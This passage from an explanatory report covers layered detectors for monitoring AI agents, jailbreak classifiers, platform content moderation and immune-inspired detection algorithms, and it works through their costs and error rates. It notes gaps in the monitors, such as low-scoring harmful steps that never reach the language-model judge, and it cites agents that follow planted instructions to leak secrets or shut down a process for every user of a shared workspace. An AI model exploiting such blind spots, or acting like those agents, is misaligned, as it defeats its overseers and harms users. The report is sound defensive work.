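A cascade of this kind flags a session only if both detectors flag it. An operator could instead flag a session if either detector does. With independent errors, the recall and false-positive rate are then

recall = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)

false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

Both are at least as high as for either detector alone. The next table compares the options for the 100,000 sessions, assuming the examination has the same error rates on every session.

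| Arrangement | Misbehaving sessions flagged (of 10) | False alarms | Precision | Cost compared with examining everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Examination alone | 9.0 | 2,000 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Both must flag | 8.6 | 20 | 30% | 1.1% |
| Either may flag | 9.95 | 2,980 | 0.3% | 99% |

The "either" arrangement requires a lot of examination because the second stage has to read every session that the screen did *not* flag, which is most of them. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports the same problem in a system that checks requests to models that handle images and text. In its best case, the "either" arrangement raised recall from 0.88 to 0.92 and the false-positive rate from 0.026 to 0.043, but still sent 58% of requests to the second stage. Running the second stage on everything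 cost 1.7 times as much as the whole system, and only 1.1 or 1.2 times as much on another test set.

The same paper corrects an earlier implementation that counted detections as if either stage could flag any request, but calculated costs as if the second stage read only the requests the first had flagged. No single system could have had both the high recall and the low cost. Comparing published cascades therefore requires checking which cases reach the second stage.

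A third option is for the first detector to decide the cases with high or low scores and pass on those in between. *StepShield* (2026), a study of when to intervene on rogue agents, uses fixed text patterns to give each step a confidence score. Steps that score at least 0.80 or at most 0.40 are decided immediately, and a language model judges the rest. The patterns decided 74.2% of steps, which cut the cost of monitoring by about three-quarters. The saving hardly changed when the share of rogue behaviour rose from 1% to 20%, since harmless steps accounted for most of the work. The savings are only in cost, and a harmful step that scores 0.40 or below will never reach the language model.

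### Fast and slow reasoning

*ALRPHFS* (Xiang, Zhang and Chen, 2025) borrows the terms "fast thinking" and "slow thinking" for the two tiers of a detector for single agents. Before the agent runs, a language model turns records of harmful behaviour into short general descriptions, such as carrying out a third party's planted instructions to share sensitive information. Another model invents variants of the attacks, and the system revises its descriptions whenever a variant gets past them. It undoes any revision that fails tests against new and old attacks.

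The system is also refined using harmless cases that resemble attacks. In one, an agent found an email asking for stored passwords and warned its user instead of sending them. An early version flagged the agent because its warning contained the same words as the attack. The revised description applies only to agents that carry out such an instruction.

During a run, the system summarises each request or planned action in the same general style and compares it with the stored descriptions:

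score = α × keyword match + (1 − α) × similarity in meaning

If the score is above a threshold, fast thinking blocks the action at once. Everything else goes to slow thinking, in which a language model reasons through the case in several steps. Either stage can block an action on its own.

Xiang and colleagues removed the slow stage in a test on TrustAgent, a collection of tasks in which agents can cause harm without any attacker. The share of harmful runs that went undetected rose from 22% to 52%, while the false-positive rate fell from 22% to 11%. The slow stage therefore caught many harmful runs that the fast stage missed, but it also roughly doubled the false-positive rate.

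Detection also still used many tokens. With GPT-4o mini, the full system took about 5,700 tokens per task on tests without attackers, compared with about 3,300 for the same model simply prompted to judge the risk. The extra tokens may well be justified, since accuracy was 81% rather than 55%. But the fast stage mainly blocks familiar attacks quickly, and too few cases end there to save many tokens.

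### A direct comparison

The November 2026 version of Gosmar and Dahl's study allows a comparison of several arrangements on the same 1,000 synthetic messages. "Rules alone" refers to the four text patterns, and the language model is Gemma 4 12B.

| Arrangement | Attacks flagged (of 500) | Harmless messages flagged (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 130 | 50 |
| Language model alone | 419 | 57 |
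| Either may flag | 419 | 84 |
| Both must flag | 130 | 23 |
| Two trusted rules act alone, the model decides the rest | 419 | 57 |

The rules caught no attack that Gemma had missed, so accepting a flag from either detector added 27 false alarms to Gemma's and caught no more attacks. When both had to flag a message, recall could be no higher than that of the rules, so the combination caught the same 130 attacks as the rules and missed the other 370.

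The two detectors also made some of the same mistakes. Gemma flagged 23 (46%) of the 50 harmless messages that the rules had flagged, but only 34 (8%) of the other 450. If their errors had been independent, Gemma would have flagged about six of the 50. The attack phrases in those messages, some quoted from real attacks, probably triggered both detectors.

For the last arrangement, which they call a cascade, Gosmar and Dahl chose two rules before counting any results. One matches requests for sensitive files and the other matches attempts to switch on a "developer mode". Messages that match either rule are flagged without calling Gemma, which judges all the others. The cascade gave exactly the same results as Gemma alone and avoided 89 of the 1,000 calls to the model. At an average of 9.5 seconds per call, that saved about 14 minutes out of two hours and 38 minutes. Sending Gemma only the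 messages that any rule had flagged would have cut the calls to 180, but it would have missed those 370 attacks.

The rules were more useful with Qwen3 8B, which misses more attacks at its default thresholds. On its own, it flagged 217 attacks and 11 harmless messages. When the rules and the behavioural check could also raise flags, the totals rose to 276 attacks and 58 harmless messages. A detector that takes little compute can therefore help a model that flags few messages, but an operator has to measure its effect on the particular model.

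Half of the test messages were attacks. If the real rate were 1 in 1,000, and recall stayed at 83.8% and the false-positive rate at 11.4%, Gemma would catch about 84 of the 100 attacks in 100,000 messages and raise about 11,400 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 88% to about 0.7%. Checking all 100,000 messages would also take the laptop 11 days.

Ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms, since Gosmar and Dahl deliberately made the harmless messages difficult to classify. But even a 1% false-positive rate would give a precision of only about 8%. The messages Gemma flags would therefore need further checking, even though it is the slow and expensive detector in this system.

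### Two tiers in commercial systems

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview in September 2026, monitors agents running on the company's cloud platform. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical methods and small machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions. A language model then judges whether each flagged session is a threat and explains why. A further layer examines individual tool calls and their parameters. The whole system works from logs, so, like a continuous listener, it doesn't delay the agents but can't block an action.

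*Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an inventory agent with a tool that lists a company's stock. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly until it has fetched the whole catalogue. The agent has caused no error and broken no explicit rule, but its pattern of use is unusual. Statistics can show that the number of calls is high, but not whether the user is checking the stock or copying the catalogue for a competitor, so the language model has to answer questions like this.

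The logs may not show whether an agent misbehaved, though, because that can depend on who the user is and what the company allows. Google plans to let customers describe their own anomalies in ordinary language, combine those descriptions with fixed rules, and test the result on past traffic. Its overview describes this design but gives no recall or false-positive rate.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, an October 2026 report by the cloud data company Snowflake, staff reviewed 610 internal sessions that one of the company's detectors had flagged. They confirmed 21 and found that 561 were authorised work, such as security reviews and permission checks that resembled attacks. The other 28 remained unsettled. The detector's precision was therefore 3.4%, or 8% if every unsettled case was real. Snowflake warns that these figures don't measure accuracy in production, but they show realistically what an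 examination has to sort through.

Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* describes a two-stage system. A small model screens each agent's record of actions, and a larger one reassesses the flagged records with more information, such as the user's role and permissions. In about 12,000 records from engineering staff, the system flagged three people. One was a real case, in which an agent had shut down a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two were false alarms, in which software development looked like someone mapping a network.

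One confirmed case in 12,000 records is close to the base rate in the worked example, and one correct flag in three is close to its 30% precision, but with numbers this small, the match could easily be chance. To look for missed cases, Snowflake also had three other models review every record, including those its system had passed. This is sensible but takes a lot of computation. Snowflake does not report how many missed cases they found.

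Much of the second tier's benefit seems to come from the extra information about permissions. In a separate trial on about 6,000 sessions from people whose job is to attack systems, the detector at first found risky activity by every participant. It issued no alerts once it took their authorisation into account. A second tier that only read the same log more carefully might still have issued alerts, because the attacks were real and only the permission made them acceptable.

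### How strongly to respond

When a detector flags something, the operator must still decide whether to act. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is costly because most signals are false, but ignoring them makes the detector useless.

Let p be the probability that an agent is misbehaving, H the harm it will do if left alone, and C the cost of interrupting it if it is harmless. Waiting costs p × H on average, and acting costs (1 − p) × C, assuming that the action prevents all the harm. Acting is cheaper when

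p > C / (C + H)

Suppose isolating the vendor agent would lose $250 in bookings if the agent were harmless, and leaving it alone would cost $1,000 if it were misbehaving. The operator should isolate it if p is above 250 / (250 + 1,000), or 20%. After a flag from the screen alone, p is about 0.9%, so isolation would be a mistake. After both tiers have flagged the session, p is about 30%, so isolation is better than doing nothing.

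However, the operator has milder options, which cost less when the agent is harmless and prevent less harm when it isn't. For each of these, H in the formula is the harm that the option would prevent. The amounts below are illustrative.

| Step | Cost if the agent is harmless | Harm prevented if it is misbehaving | Better than nothing when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra logging | $0.10 | $50 | 0.2% |
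| Rate limit on tool calls | $2 | $400 | 0.5% |
| Human approval of payments | $10 | $800 | 1.2% |
| Isolation | $250 | $1,000 | 20% |

A stronger step should also have a lower expected cost than the next milder one. Compared with human approval, isolation costs $240 more for a harmless agent and prevents $200 more harm from a misbehaving one, so it is the better choice only when p exceeds 240 / (240 + 200), or about 55%. If the operator can use only one step at a time, the cheapest policy is therefore to do nothing when p is below 0.2%, add logging up to about 0.5%, limit the rate of tool calls up to about 2%, require approval up to about 55%, and isolate the agent above that.

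A flag from the screen alone then justifies a rate limit, which would cost about $2,000 for the 1,000 harmless sessions and prevent about $3,800 of harm from the 9.5 misbehaving ones. If both tiers flag a session, its payments should need approval, but isolating it should wait for further evidence, such as a person's review. Some detectors modelled on the immune system similarly require signs of both damage and an intruder before a strong response.

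The harm also depends on what the agent is about to do. Looking up a train fare can't do much damage, but a payment or a database deletion may be irreversible, so a much lower probability of misbehavior justifies stopping it. When slow thinking is inconclusive, Xiang and colleagues' detector lets reversible or low-risk actions proceed under monitoring and holds irreversible or high-risk ones until it has gathered more evidence. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* describes a similar safeguard, in which Gemini should ask the user for explicit confirmation before taking a high-impact action.

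Waiting can be useful if more evidence will arrive. A second flag on the same agent would raise p from 0.9% to about 47% if the two flags were independent, but often they won't be. An agent that the screen flagged because its customers take long trips will probably be flagged again next week for the same reason.

All of these rules need a real probability, but many detectors provide only a score. Google Cloud attaches a confidence value between 0 and 1 to each finding, but defines it as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly, which may be harmless. A score can also reflect the wrong base rate. Suppose a detector gives a session a score of 0.9, and in a test set where half the sessions were attacks, 90% of those with that score were attacks, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one session in 1,000 is an attack in deployment, the odds fall to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.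 An operator who read the score as a 90% chance of an attack would isolate the agent, when the correct response under the table above is only a rate limit.

The right response may also depend on the kind of attack. In Gosmar and Dahl's tests, Gemma flagged 44 of 50 false-identity attacks, but put only eight of them in the correct category and mistook most of the others for prompt injection. A system that revoked stolen credentials only after an "identity" alert would have left most of those credentials active.

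## How does content moderation divide the work between fast and slow checks?

Content moderation means finding and removing posts that break a platform's rules. Large internet companies have combined fast and slow checks for this since at least 2011, when *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Pohl and colleagues) described Google's tiered system for blocking harmful advertisements. Google used tiers because missing a bad advertisement and blocking a good one were both expensive. Platforms now judge far more cases than most operators of AI agents ever will, and some publish their error rates.

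### The route of one post

Suppose someone uploads a video that warns viewers about a scam and includes ten seconds of the scammers' advertisement. The steps below combine checks that several companies have described.

The platform first compares the upload with material it has already judged. It can do this with a hash, a short code computed from a file. Image hashes usually stay nearly the same when someone resizes the picture. Facebook, for example, has compared uploaded photos with hashes of known child abuse images. Like the signatures used in intrusion detection, hashes are quick to check but can't find new material. They also don't capture context, so this video could correctly match the scam advertisement even though the video is a warning.

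A small classifier then gives the video a risk score, and most uploads get no further checks. This one probably scores highly because it contains the scam's images and words. A large model next examines it together with the relevant rule, and may identify it as a warning.

If the case is still unclear, a person may decide, though human review is shrinking. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes Meta's plan to replace much of its contractors' work with tools built on language models. According to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*, people will still play a large role in account appeals and reports to the police.

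If the platform removes the video, the uploader can usually appeal. In a filing with California's attorney general, TikTok says that it notifies people of a removal, gives the reason and offers an appeal. The final decision can then become a training example. If a reviewer restores the video, that example can help the next classifier tell warnings from scams, but if the mistaken removal stands, the classifier may learn to remove more warnings.

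### Judging fewer images

*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google reduced the number of images its language model had to review. The system started with 400 million advertising images from 30 days and looked for ones that were unsuitable for families. It picked candidates that resembled known violations, came from accounts with earlier violations or scored highly on older models. It then dropped duplicates, inactive images and images that already had a label, and took a varied sample of the rest. About 400,000 images, or 0.1%, reached the language model.

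The system copied each verdict to near-identical images, which doubled the number of advertisements it labelled as violations. It also used the labels to choose candidates for the next round. It labelled about twice as many images as violations as an older system that didn't use a language model, and with higher precision, so it must have found at least roughly twice as many real violations. Qiao and colleagues report that it helped remove more than 15% of the views of violating image advertisements under this policy.

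Copying verdicts also copies mistakes. If wrong verdicts spread as widely as right ones, each advertisement that the model wrongly rejected would cause one other to be rejected, on average. The method would also be risky for agents, because identical tool calls can deserve different verdicts.

### Filtering videos at TikTok

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade for moderating videos at TikTok. The first tier, called the router, keeps a bank of "seed" videos of known kinds of violation. It converts each upload into a vector and passes the video to the next tier if that vector is close to a seed's. The router needs no labelled training data, and staff can respond to a new kind of violation by adding seeds.

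The second tier is a model that handles both images and text and answers "Yes" or "No" to a question about the video. If its raw scores for the two answers are a and b, the system computes

p(violation) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

With a = 2 and b = 1, this gives 0.73, which the platform can compare with a threshold. Without training for this task, the model reached an F1 score of 0.31 at its best threshold, below a conventional classifier's 0.37. After training on 300,000 examples, a third of them moderation decisions, it reached 0.61.

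The router drops 97.5% of videos, so only 2.5% reach the large model. Wang and colleagues say the system uses 1.5% of the computation needed to run the large model on every video, but they don't explain how this figure can be lower than 2.5%. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the number of automatic actions rose by 41% and precision rose by 19%.

The gain in precision doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people lost videos by mistake. If the gain is relative, correct actions rose by about 68% (1.41 × 1.19 = 1.68), but wrong actions fell only if precision started above about 60%. The paper doesn't give the starting figure.

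The test set has a similar gap because Wang and colleagues drew all 50,000 test videos from the router's output. This is sensible for testing the large model, which will have to judge such videos, but it gives no information about violations the router dropped. They acknowledge that the router may miss some.

### Checking a chatbot while it writes

AI companies use cascades on the text their models produce. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safeguards. The system covers questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples for it from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow.

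The first tier is a linear probe on the activations of Claude, Anthropic's model. For every token, it multiplies the activations from all layers by learned weights and adds up the results. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example with Google's open Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a small separate model.

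A single odd word could produce a high score, so the system uses a moving average of scores over recent tokens. Training is harder because each example has one label for the whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. The training method therefore gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores highest, so a low score on a harmless opening adds little to the training loss.

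If the average passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, examines the prompt and the response together. The final score combines both tiers:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the exchanges the probe sent. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have made Claude far less useful.

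The table compares four designs. The third column counts attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

| Design | Compute (first row = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
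| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, from 0.38% in an earlier study to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% in the table, and the cascade without a probe refused slightly less. The 0.05% counts all refusals, including those of any real attacks, so it is roughly an upper limit on the false-positive rate.

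The evidence that the final system protects better is weaker than the evidence that it costs less. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the rate for the cascade without a probe, they would have found 1.7 on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. Even at the rate in the first row, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time, if attempts were independent.

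The probe seems to add different information. Its scores agreed less with the external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining it with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. This fits the earlier advice to pair detectors that use different kinds of evidence. Other designs are possible. OpenAI's first tier checks the topic, such as whether the text concerns biology, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites a cascade made entirely of probes, each using more compute than the last.

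### What was immune about the Facebook Immune System?

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes software that checked every action on Facebook, from viewing a page to sending a message. In March 2011 it made 25 billion checks a day, with peaks of 650,000 a second. If a user was waiting for the result, the check had to take less than 50 milliseconds.

The classifiers were standard ones, such as random forests and logistic regression, and staff combined them through written rules. One sample rule moved a message to the spam folder if it contained a link, the fake-account classifier scored above 0.41, and the bad-link classifier scored above 0.74. Stein and colleagues cite research on spam, malware and machine learning against opponents who adapt, but none on immunology.

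The resemblance to an immune system is in how the parts worked together. All the classifiers shared a memory of past activity, which the system updated at three speeds:

- Within 10 to 15 milliseconds, it updated simple counts, such as how often a link had appeared in the past hour.
- Within 5 to 10 seconds, it updated more complex records about links and internet addresses.
- Once a day, it computed figures that needed all the day's data, such as how many different people had posted a link.

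An attack found in chat could therefore help detect the same attack in wall posts. Staff could also load new classifiers without restarting anything, which mattered because attackers kept changing their methods.

User reports were perhaps the part most like an immune system, because they supplied evidence of harm as well as of a suspicious message. Facebook treated an account as infected with malware if a classifier suspected many of its messages and many of the owner's friends marked them as spam. Attackers could file false reports, so the system considered each reporter's reputation and limited the number of reports. Ye and Steinhardt later used a similar remedy for agents that report one another.

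Stein and colleagues cared more about speed than accuracy. They would rather respond today with a 2% false-positive rate, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than tomorrow with a 1% rate, when it affects 100,000. They also chose evidence that was hard for attackers to change. A spammer can easily reword a message but needs a network of other computers to hide an internet address. Facebook sometimes hid its response by letting a suspected phishing account see its own messages while nobody else could. The attacker then took longer to notice the defence and adapt.

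### From posts to accounts

Attackers can get around per-account limits by spreading their activity over many accounts. If 200 accounts each post the same link five times in an hour, each stays below a limit of 20 posts, but a counter attached to the link reaches 1,000. The Facebook Immune System kept counters of this kind. A popular news story can produce the same count, so the platform also needs other evidence, such as the age of the accounts. Stein and colleagues found that fake accounts were younger on average, because the system kept finding and disabling them.

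Shared timing is another clue that accounts are coordinated. Suppose a million accounts each post once a day at a random minute. The chance that two particular accounts choose the same minute three days running is 1 in 1,440³, or about one in 3 billion. But a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so around 170 pairs would match by chance. Requiring a match on a fourth day reduces the expected number to about 0.1. Real people don't post at random times, and many react to the same football match or news report, so a platform would need a baseline from ordinary accounts and a longer series of matches.

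A detector can combine such clues in a graph that connects accounts if they repeatedly post the same content or links at nearly the same time. A dense cluster of connections suggests coordination. Because the connections represent similar behaviour rather than messages, the graph can help detect coordinated accounts even if they never contact each other on the platform.

Language models make content weaker evidence, because each account can word the same claim differently. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a Pakistani network that used AI to choose targets, write in several languages and produce realistic videos. In a separate Iranian network, some accounts posed as creators, such as political scientists, and others amplified their posts. It began targeting English speakers in summer 2025, and Meta removed it in the last quarter of that year, before it had built a real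 audience.

Matching text would do little against original posts by a fake political scientist, but the accounts that amplify those posts still have to direct attention to them. Varying when those accounts act helps hide their connection, but also makes the campaign less concentrated. These cases are only indirect evidence about accounts that AI agents run on their own, because Meta describes AI as a tool the networks use. The same approach could help detect groups of agents whose individual actions look harmless.

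A mistake about a group affects more people than a mistake about a post. Fans and campaigners share links at the same time, as covert networks do, and a covert network may operate inside a real community. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced a rule change intended to let uninvolved communities stay on the platform when such a network has targeted or taken them over.

### How often are removals wrong?

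Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one enforcement action in 11 or 12 was a mistake. Meta had earlier described its mistakes as less than 0.1% of all content. That figure is compatible with a similar precision because Meta removes less than 1% of all content. On platforms with hundreds of billions of new items a quarter, 0.1% would be hundreds of millions of mistakes.

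Meta estimates the figure by labelling a sample of the content it has acted on (*Precision*, 2025). It may have two people review an item and a third settle any disagreement. The method is reasonable, but Meta is checking its own decisions against its own rules.

IT-Online reported that TikTok removed 184.0 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, 178.0 million of them through automated systems. TikTok reinstated 8.8 million, or 4.8% of all the removed videos. TikTok (2026) presents a similar reinstatement rate for the previous quarter as evidence of accuracy. But reinstatements only include the mistakes that somebody corrected, so the true error rate could be much higher.

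The share of successful appeals is even higher. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed under the EU's law on online platforms. Reversal rates vary widely between platforms, from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN, according to a blog post by Maynard. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies that settle disputes out of court overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed, but they had reviewed only about 1,800 disputes.

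Reversal rates are a poor measure of a platform's accuracy unless the platform also reports who appeals. Suppose a platform removes 100 posts, nine of them wrongly. If, on average, half of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and a tenth of the other 91 do, the platform receives 4.5 justified appeals and 9.1 unjustified ones. If it decides every appeal correctly, it reinstates 4.5% of the removed posts and reverses 33% of the appealed decisions, while its real error rate is 9%.

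Platforms also estimate what they miss. Meta labels samples of content to measure prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, a drop Meta attributes to the use of language models. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 100,000 views contains about 100 violations. Sampling works much less well for agent operators if misbehaviour is far rarer, as in the earlier example.

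### Who pays for the mistakes?

A wrongful removal mostly harms the person who posted the content. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* describes one such removal. The British fact-checking charity had made a video to encourage critical thinking, but TikTok's automated systems flagged it as violent and criminal behaviour. TikTok removed the video, rejected the charity's appeal, and cleared the strike against the account only after the charity had completed a quiz about the guidelines.

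Independent review doesn't always help either. According to Dawn, Appeals Centre Europe, one of the EU's dispute bodies, complained that platforms often refused to engage with it.

When a platform removes less content, it makes fewer wrongful removals but exposes other users to more harm. After Meta relaxed its policies in early 2025, it reported half as many mistakes, but Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that violent content, bullying and harassment increased on Facebook. The threshold for acting should reflect both kinds of harm, but a platform that bears only a small part of either may choose a threshold that suits its budget better than its users.

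Operators of AI agents can have the same incentive. If a travel company's detector wrongly isolates the vendor agent, the company loses a commission, but the customer may lose the last available room. The customer may not learn that a detector was responsible, so they have less chance to object than someone whose video has disappeared.

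## How were ideas from the immune system turned into detection algorithms?

Since the early 1990s, researchers have built "artificial immune systems", programs that copy particular mechanisms of the body's immune system. Many are designed to detect intrusions on computers, and a few to detect faulty robots in a group. The Facebook Immune System, by contrast, took little from immunology except its name.

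### The immunology behind the algorithms

*Information fusion in the immune system* (Twycross and Aickelin, 2010) compares the body's two connected defences against harmful microbes. One of these, innate immunity, is general and acts immediately. Its cells have receptors, proteins that bind to particular molecules, and these respond to features shared by a whole class of microbes. For example, one receptor responds to the protein that forms the tails of many bacteria. Most mammals have only 10 to 15 types of receptor in that receptor's family, and the types stay the same throughout life.

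Adaptive immunity is slower and more specific than innate immunity. Its T cells and B cells build their receptors by shuffling segments of genes, so different cells bind to different molecules, called antigens. When a receptor fits an invader, the cell multiplies over several days. Some of the resulting cells survive as memory cells, so the body responds faster if the same microbe returns.

Receptors built at random sometimes fit the body's own molecules, which could lead the immune system to attack the body. A second signal reduces this risk. Dendritic cells, which belong to the innate system, collect material from tissue, carry it to the lymph nodes and present it to T cells. If a dendritic cell has also detected signs of infection or damage, it sends a second signal to T cells that bind to the material, and they become active. Without that signal, these T cells usually die or stop responding.

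The innate immune system screens material quickly and also provides evidence about where suspect material came from. Snowflake's second stage used information about permissions for a similar purpose.

### Foreign or dangerous?

According to the self/non-self theory, the immune system learns which molecules belong to the body and attacks the rest. This explains why the body rejects transplanted organs, but it less easily explains why the body tolerates food, gut bacteria and a fetus. In 1994 the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed an alternative, the danger model, in which a strong immune response depends on alarm signals from damaged or stressed cells. The body can therefore ignore foreign material that does no harm.

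Immunologists still dispute the danger model. Some object that "danger" is too vague to predict when an immune response will occur, and others think molecules from microbes are the more important trigger. Dendritic cells respond to both microbial molecules and substances from damaged tissue, so the evidence is consistent with both triggers.

A detector can use either idea, whichever theory is right about the body. Suppose the vendor agent in the travel system starts using a new currency converter. A self/non-self detector would flag the first use because the tool is unfamiliar. A danger detector would flag it only if something also went wrong, such as a series of failed payments. The self/non-self detector needs a good record of normal behaviour, while the danger detector needs a measurement that rises when harm occurs.

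### Negative selection

T cells mature in the thymus, an organ in the chest, where most cells that bind strongly to the body's own molecules die. Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, based a detection method on this process. It was the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer, according to Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, and its purpose was to detect modified files. The method has five steps:

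1. Collect strings of data that represent normal activity.
2. Generate random strings of the same length as candidate detectors.
3. Discard every candidate that matches a normal string.
4. Compare the remaining detectors with new data.
5. Raise a flag if any detector matches.

Under a common matching rule called "r-contiguous bits", two strings match if they have the same values in at least r neighbouring positions. Suppose a string records an agent's last four actions, with 0 for reading a page and 1 for sending a message. The normal strings are 0001 and 0011, and r is 2.

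| Candidate | Comparison with the normal strings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0111 | Last two positions agree with 0011 | Discard |
| 1000 | Middle two positions agree with 0001 | Discard |
| 0110 | No two neighbouring positions agree with either | Keep |
| 1100 | No two neighbouring positions agree with either | Keep |

Of the 16 possible strings, only 0100, 0110, 1100 and 1110 survive. If the agent then produces 0101, the system raises a flag because the first two positions match those of 0100. The four detectors flag 12 of the 14 strings missing from the normal record. They can't flag 1001 or 1011, because any detector that matched either would also match a normal string.

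The value of r determines how broad each detector is. With r = 2, a detector matches eight of the 16 four-bit strings, but with r = 3 it matches only three. Narrower detectors leave fewer unavoidable gaps, but the system needs more detectors.

The method's main advantages are that it is distributable, local and tunable, according to D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman (1997), in *A Distributed Approach to Anomaly Detection*. Suppose each detector has an independent 1% chance of matching an abnormal string. The chance that at least one of n detectors matches is

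1 − 0.99ⁿ

The detection rate is 63% for 100 detectors and 95% for 300. Three computers could each run 100 different detectors and share their alarms. If an attacker disabled one computer, the other two would still catch 87%.

Unlike signature detection, negative selection needs no examples of attacks. *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection Theory* therefore calls it a nonspecific form of protection, although T cells belong to the specific part of the immune system. In practice, the method has scaled badly and raised many false alarms. Stibor (2009) set out to explain these problems mathematically in *Foundations of r-contiguous Matching in Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection*.

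### Clonal selection

Clonal selection improves detectors that have already found something. In the body, B cells that bind to an invader multiply, and small mutations change their receptors. The cells whose new receptors fit best are the most likely to survive. A typical algorithm copies this as follows:

1. Measure how closely each detector matches a confirmed attack.
2. Copy the best detectors, making more copies of the closer matches.
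3. Change the copies at random, with smaller changes to the closer matches.
4. Keep the best results as memory and discard weak detectors.
5. Add some new random detectors and repeat.

Suppose the attack is 110110 and the best detector is 110000, which matches it in four of six positions. One altered copy might be 010000, which matches in only three, and another might be 110100, which matches in five. The algorithm keeps the second copy, and changing one more bit can produce an exact match.

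A detector that exactly matches one attack could still miss the attacker's next variation, so it makes sense to keep several slightly altered copies of it. These copies may also match normal activity, so they should go through negative selection again before use. Xiang and colleagues' detector refines its descriptions of attacks in a similar cycle.

### The dendritic cell algorithm

The dendritic cell algorithm uses evidence of harm to identify suspicious items. It takes in a stream of possible suspects, such as programs or agents, and measurements that act as signals. Danger signals rise when something is going wrong, and safe signals rise when activity is steady. In the travel system, failed payments could be a danger signal and confirmed bookings a safe one.

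1. Create a population of artificial dendritic cells.
2. Let each cell collect a sample of recent actions, labelled with the agents that took them, and add up the signals that arrive during the same period.
3. Stop collecting when the cell's total signal reaches a limit. The limits differ, so the cells cover periods of different lengths.
4. Label the cell "dangerous" or "safe" according to the balance of its signals.
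5. For each agent, calculate the share of its collected actions that are in dangerous cells.

Safe signals usually count against danger signals. One simple rule is

balance = danger − 2 × safe

A cell with a positive balance is dangerous. The example below has four cells.

| Cell | Actions collected | Danger | Safe | Balance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vendor 3, research 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 | Dangerous |
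| B | Planner 2, research 2 | 2 | 4 | −6 | Safe |
| C | Vendor 2, planner 1 | 7 | 1 | 5 | Dangerous |
| D | Research 3, vendor 1, planner 1 | 3 | 5 | −7 | Safe |

Five of the vendor's six actions are in dangerous cells, so its score is 0.83. The planner scores 0.25 and the research agent 0.17 because each was active while payments were failing, though neither did anything wrong. With many cells, such coincidences tend to average out.

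They won't average out for an agent that is always active when something goes wrong. If the company added an agent to handle failed payments, nearly all its actions would be in dangerous cells, and it would probably score higher than the vendor. The operator would have to exempt it or find a signal that distinguishes causing a failure from repairing one.

### What makes a system "second generation"?

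First-generation artificial immune systems copied only adaptive immunity, mainly through negative and clonal selection. Second-generation systems combine innate and adaptive mechanisms, so they need at least two levels of information, one about the suspect item and another about the condition of the system around it. Twycross and Aickelin argue that this approach suits problems with noisy measurements and an unknown delay between an attack and its effects. An artificial dendritic cell can help with the delay because it collects items and signals over a period, so they don't need to coincide exactly.

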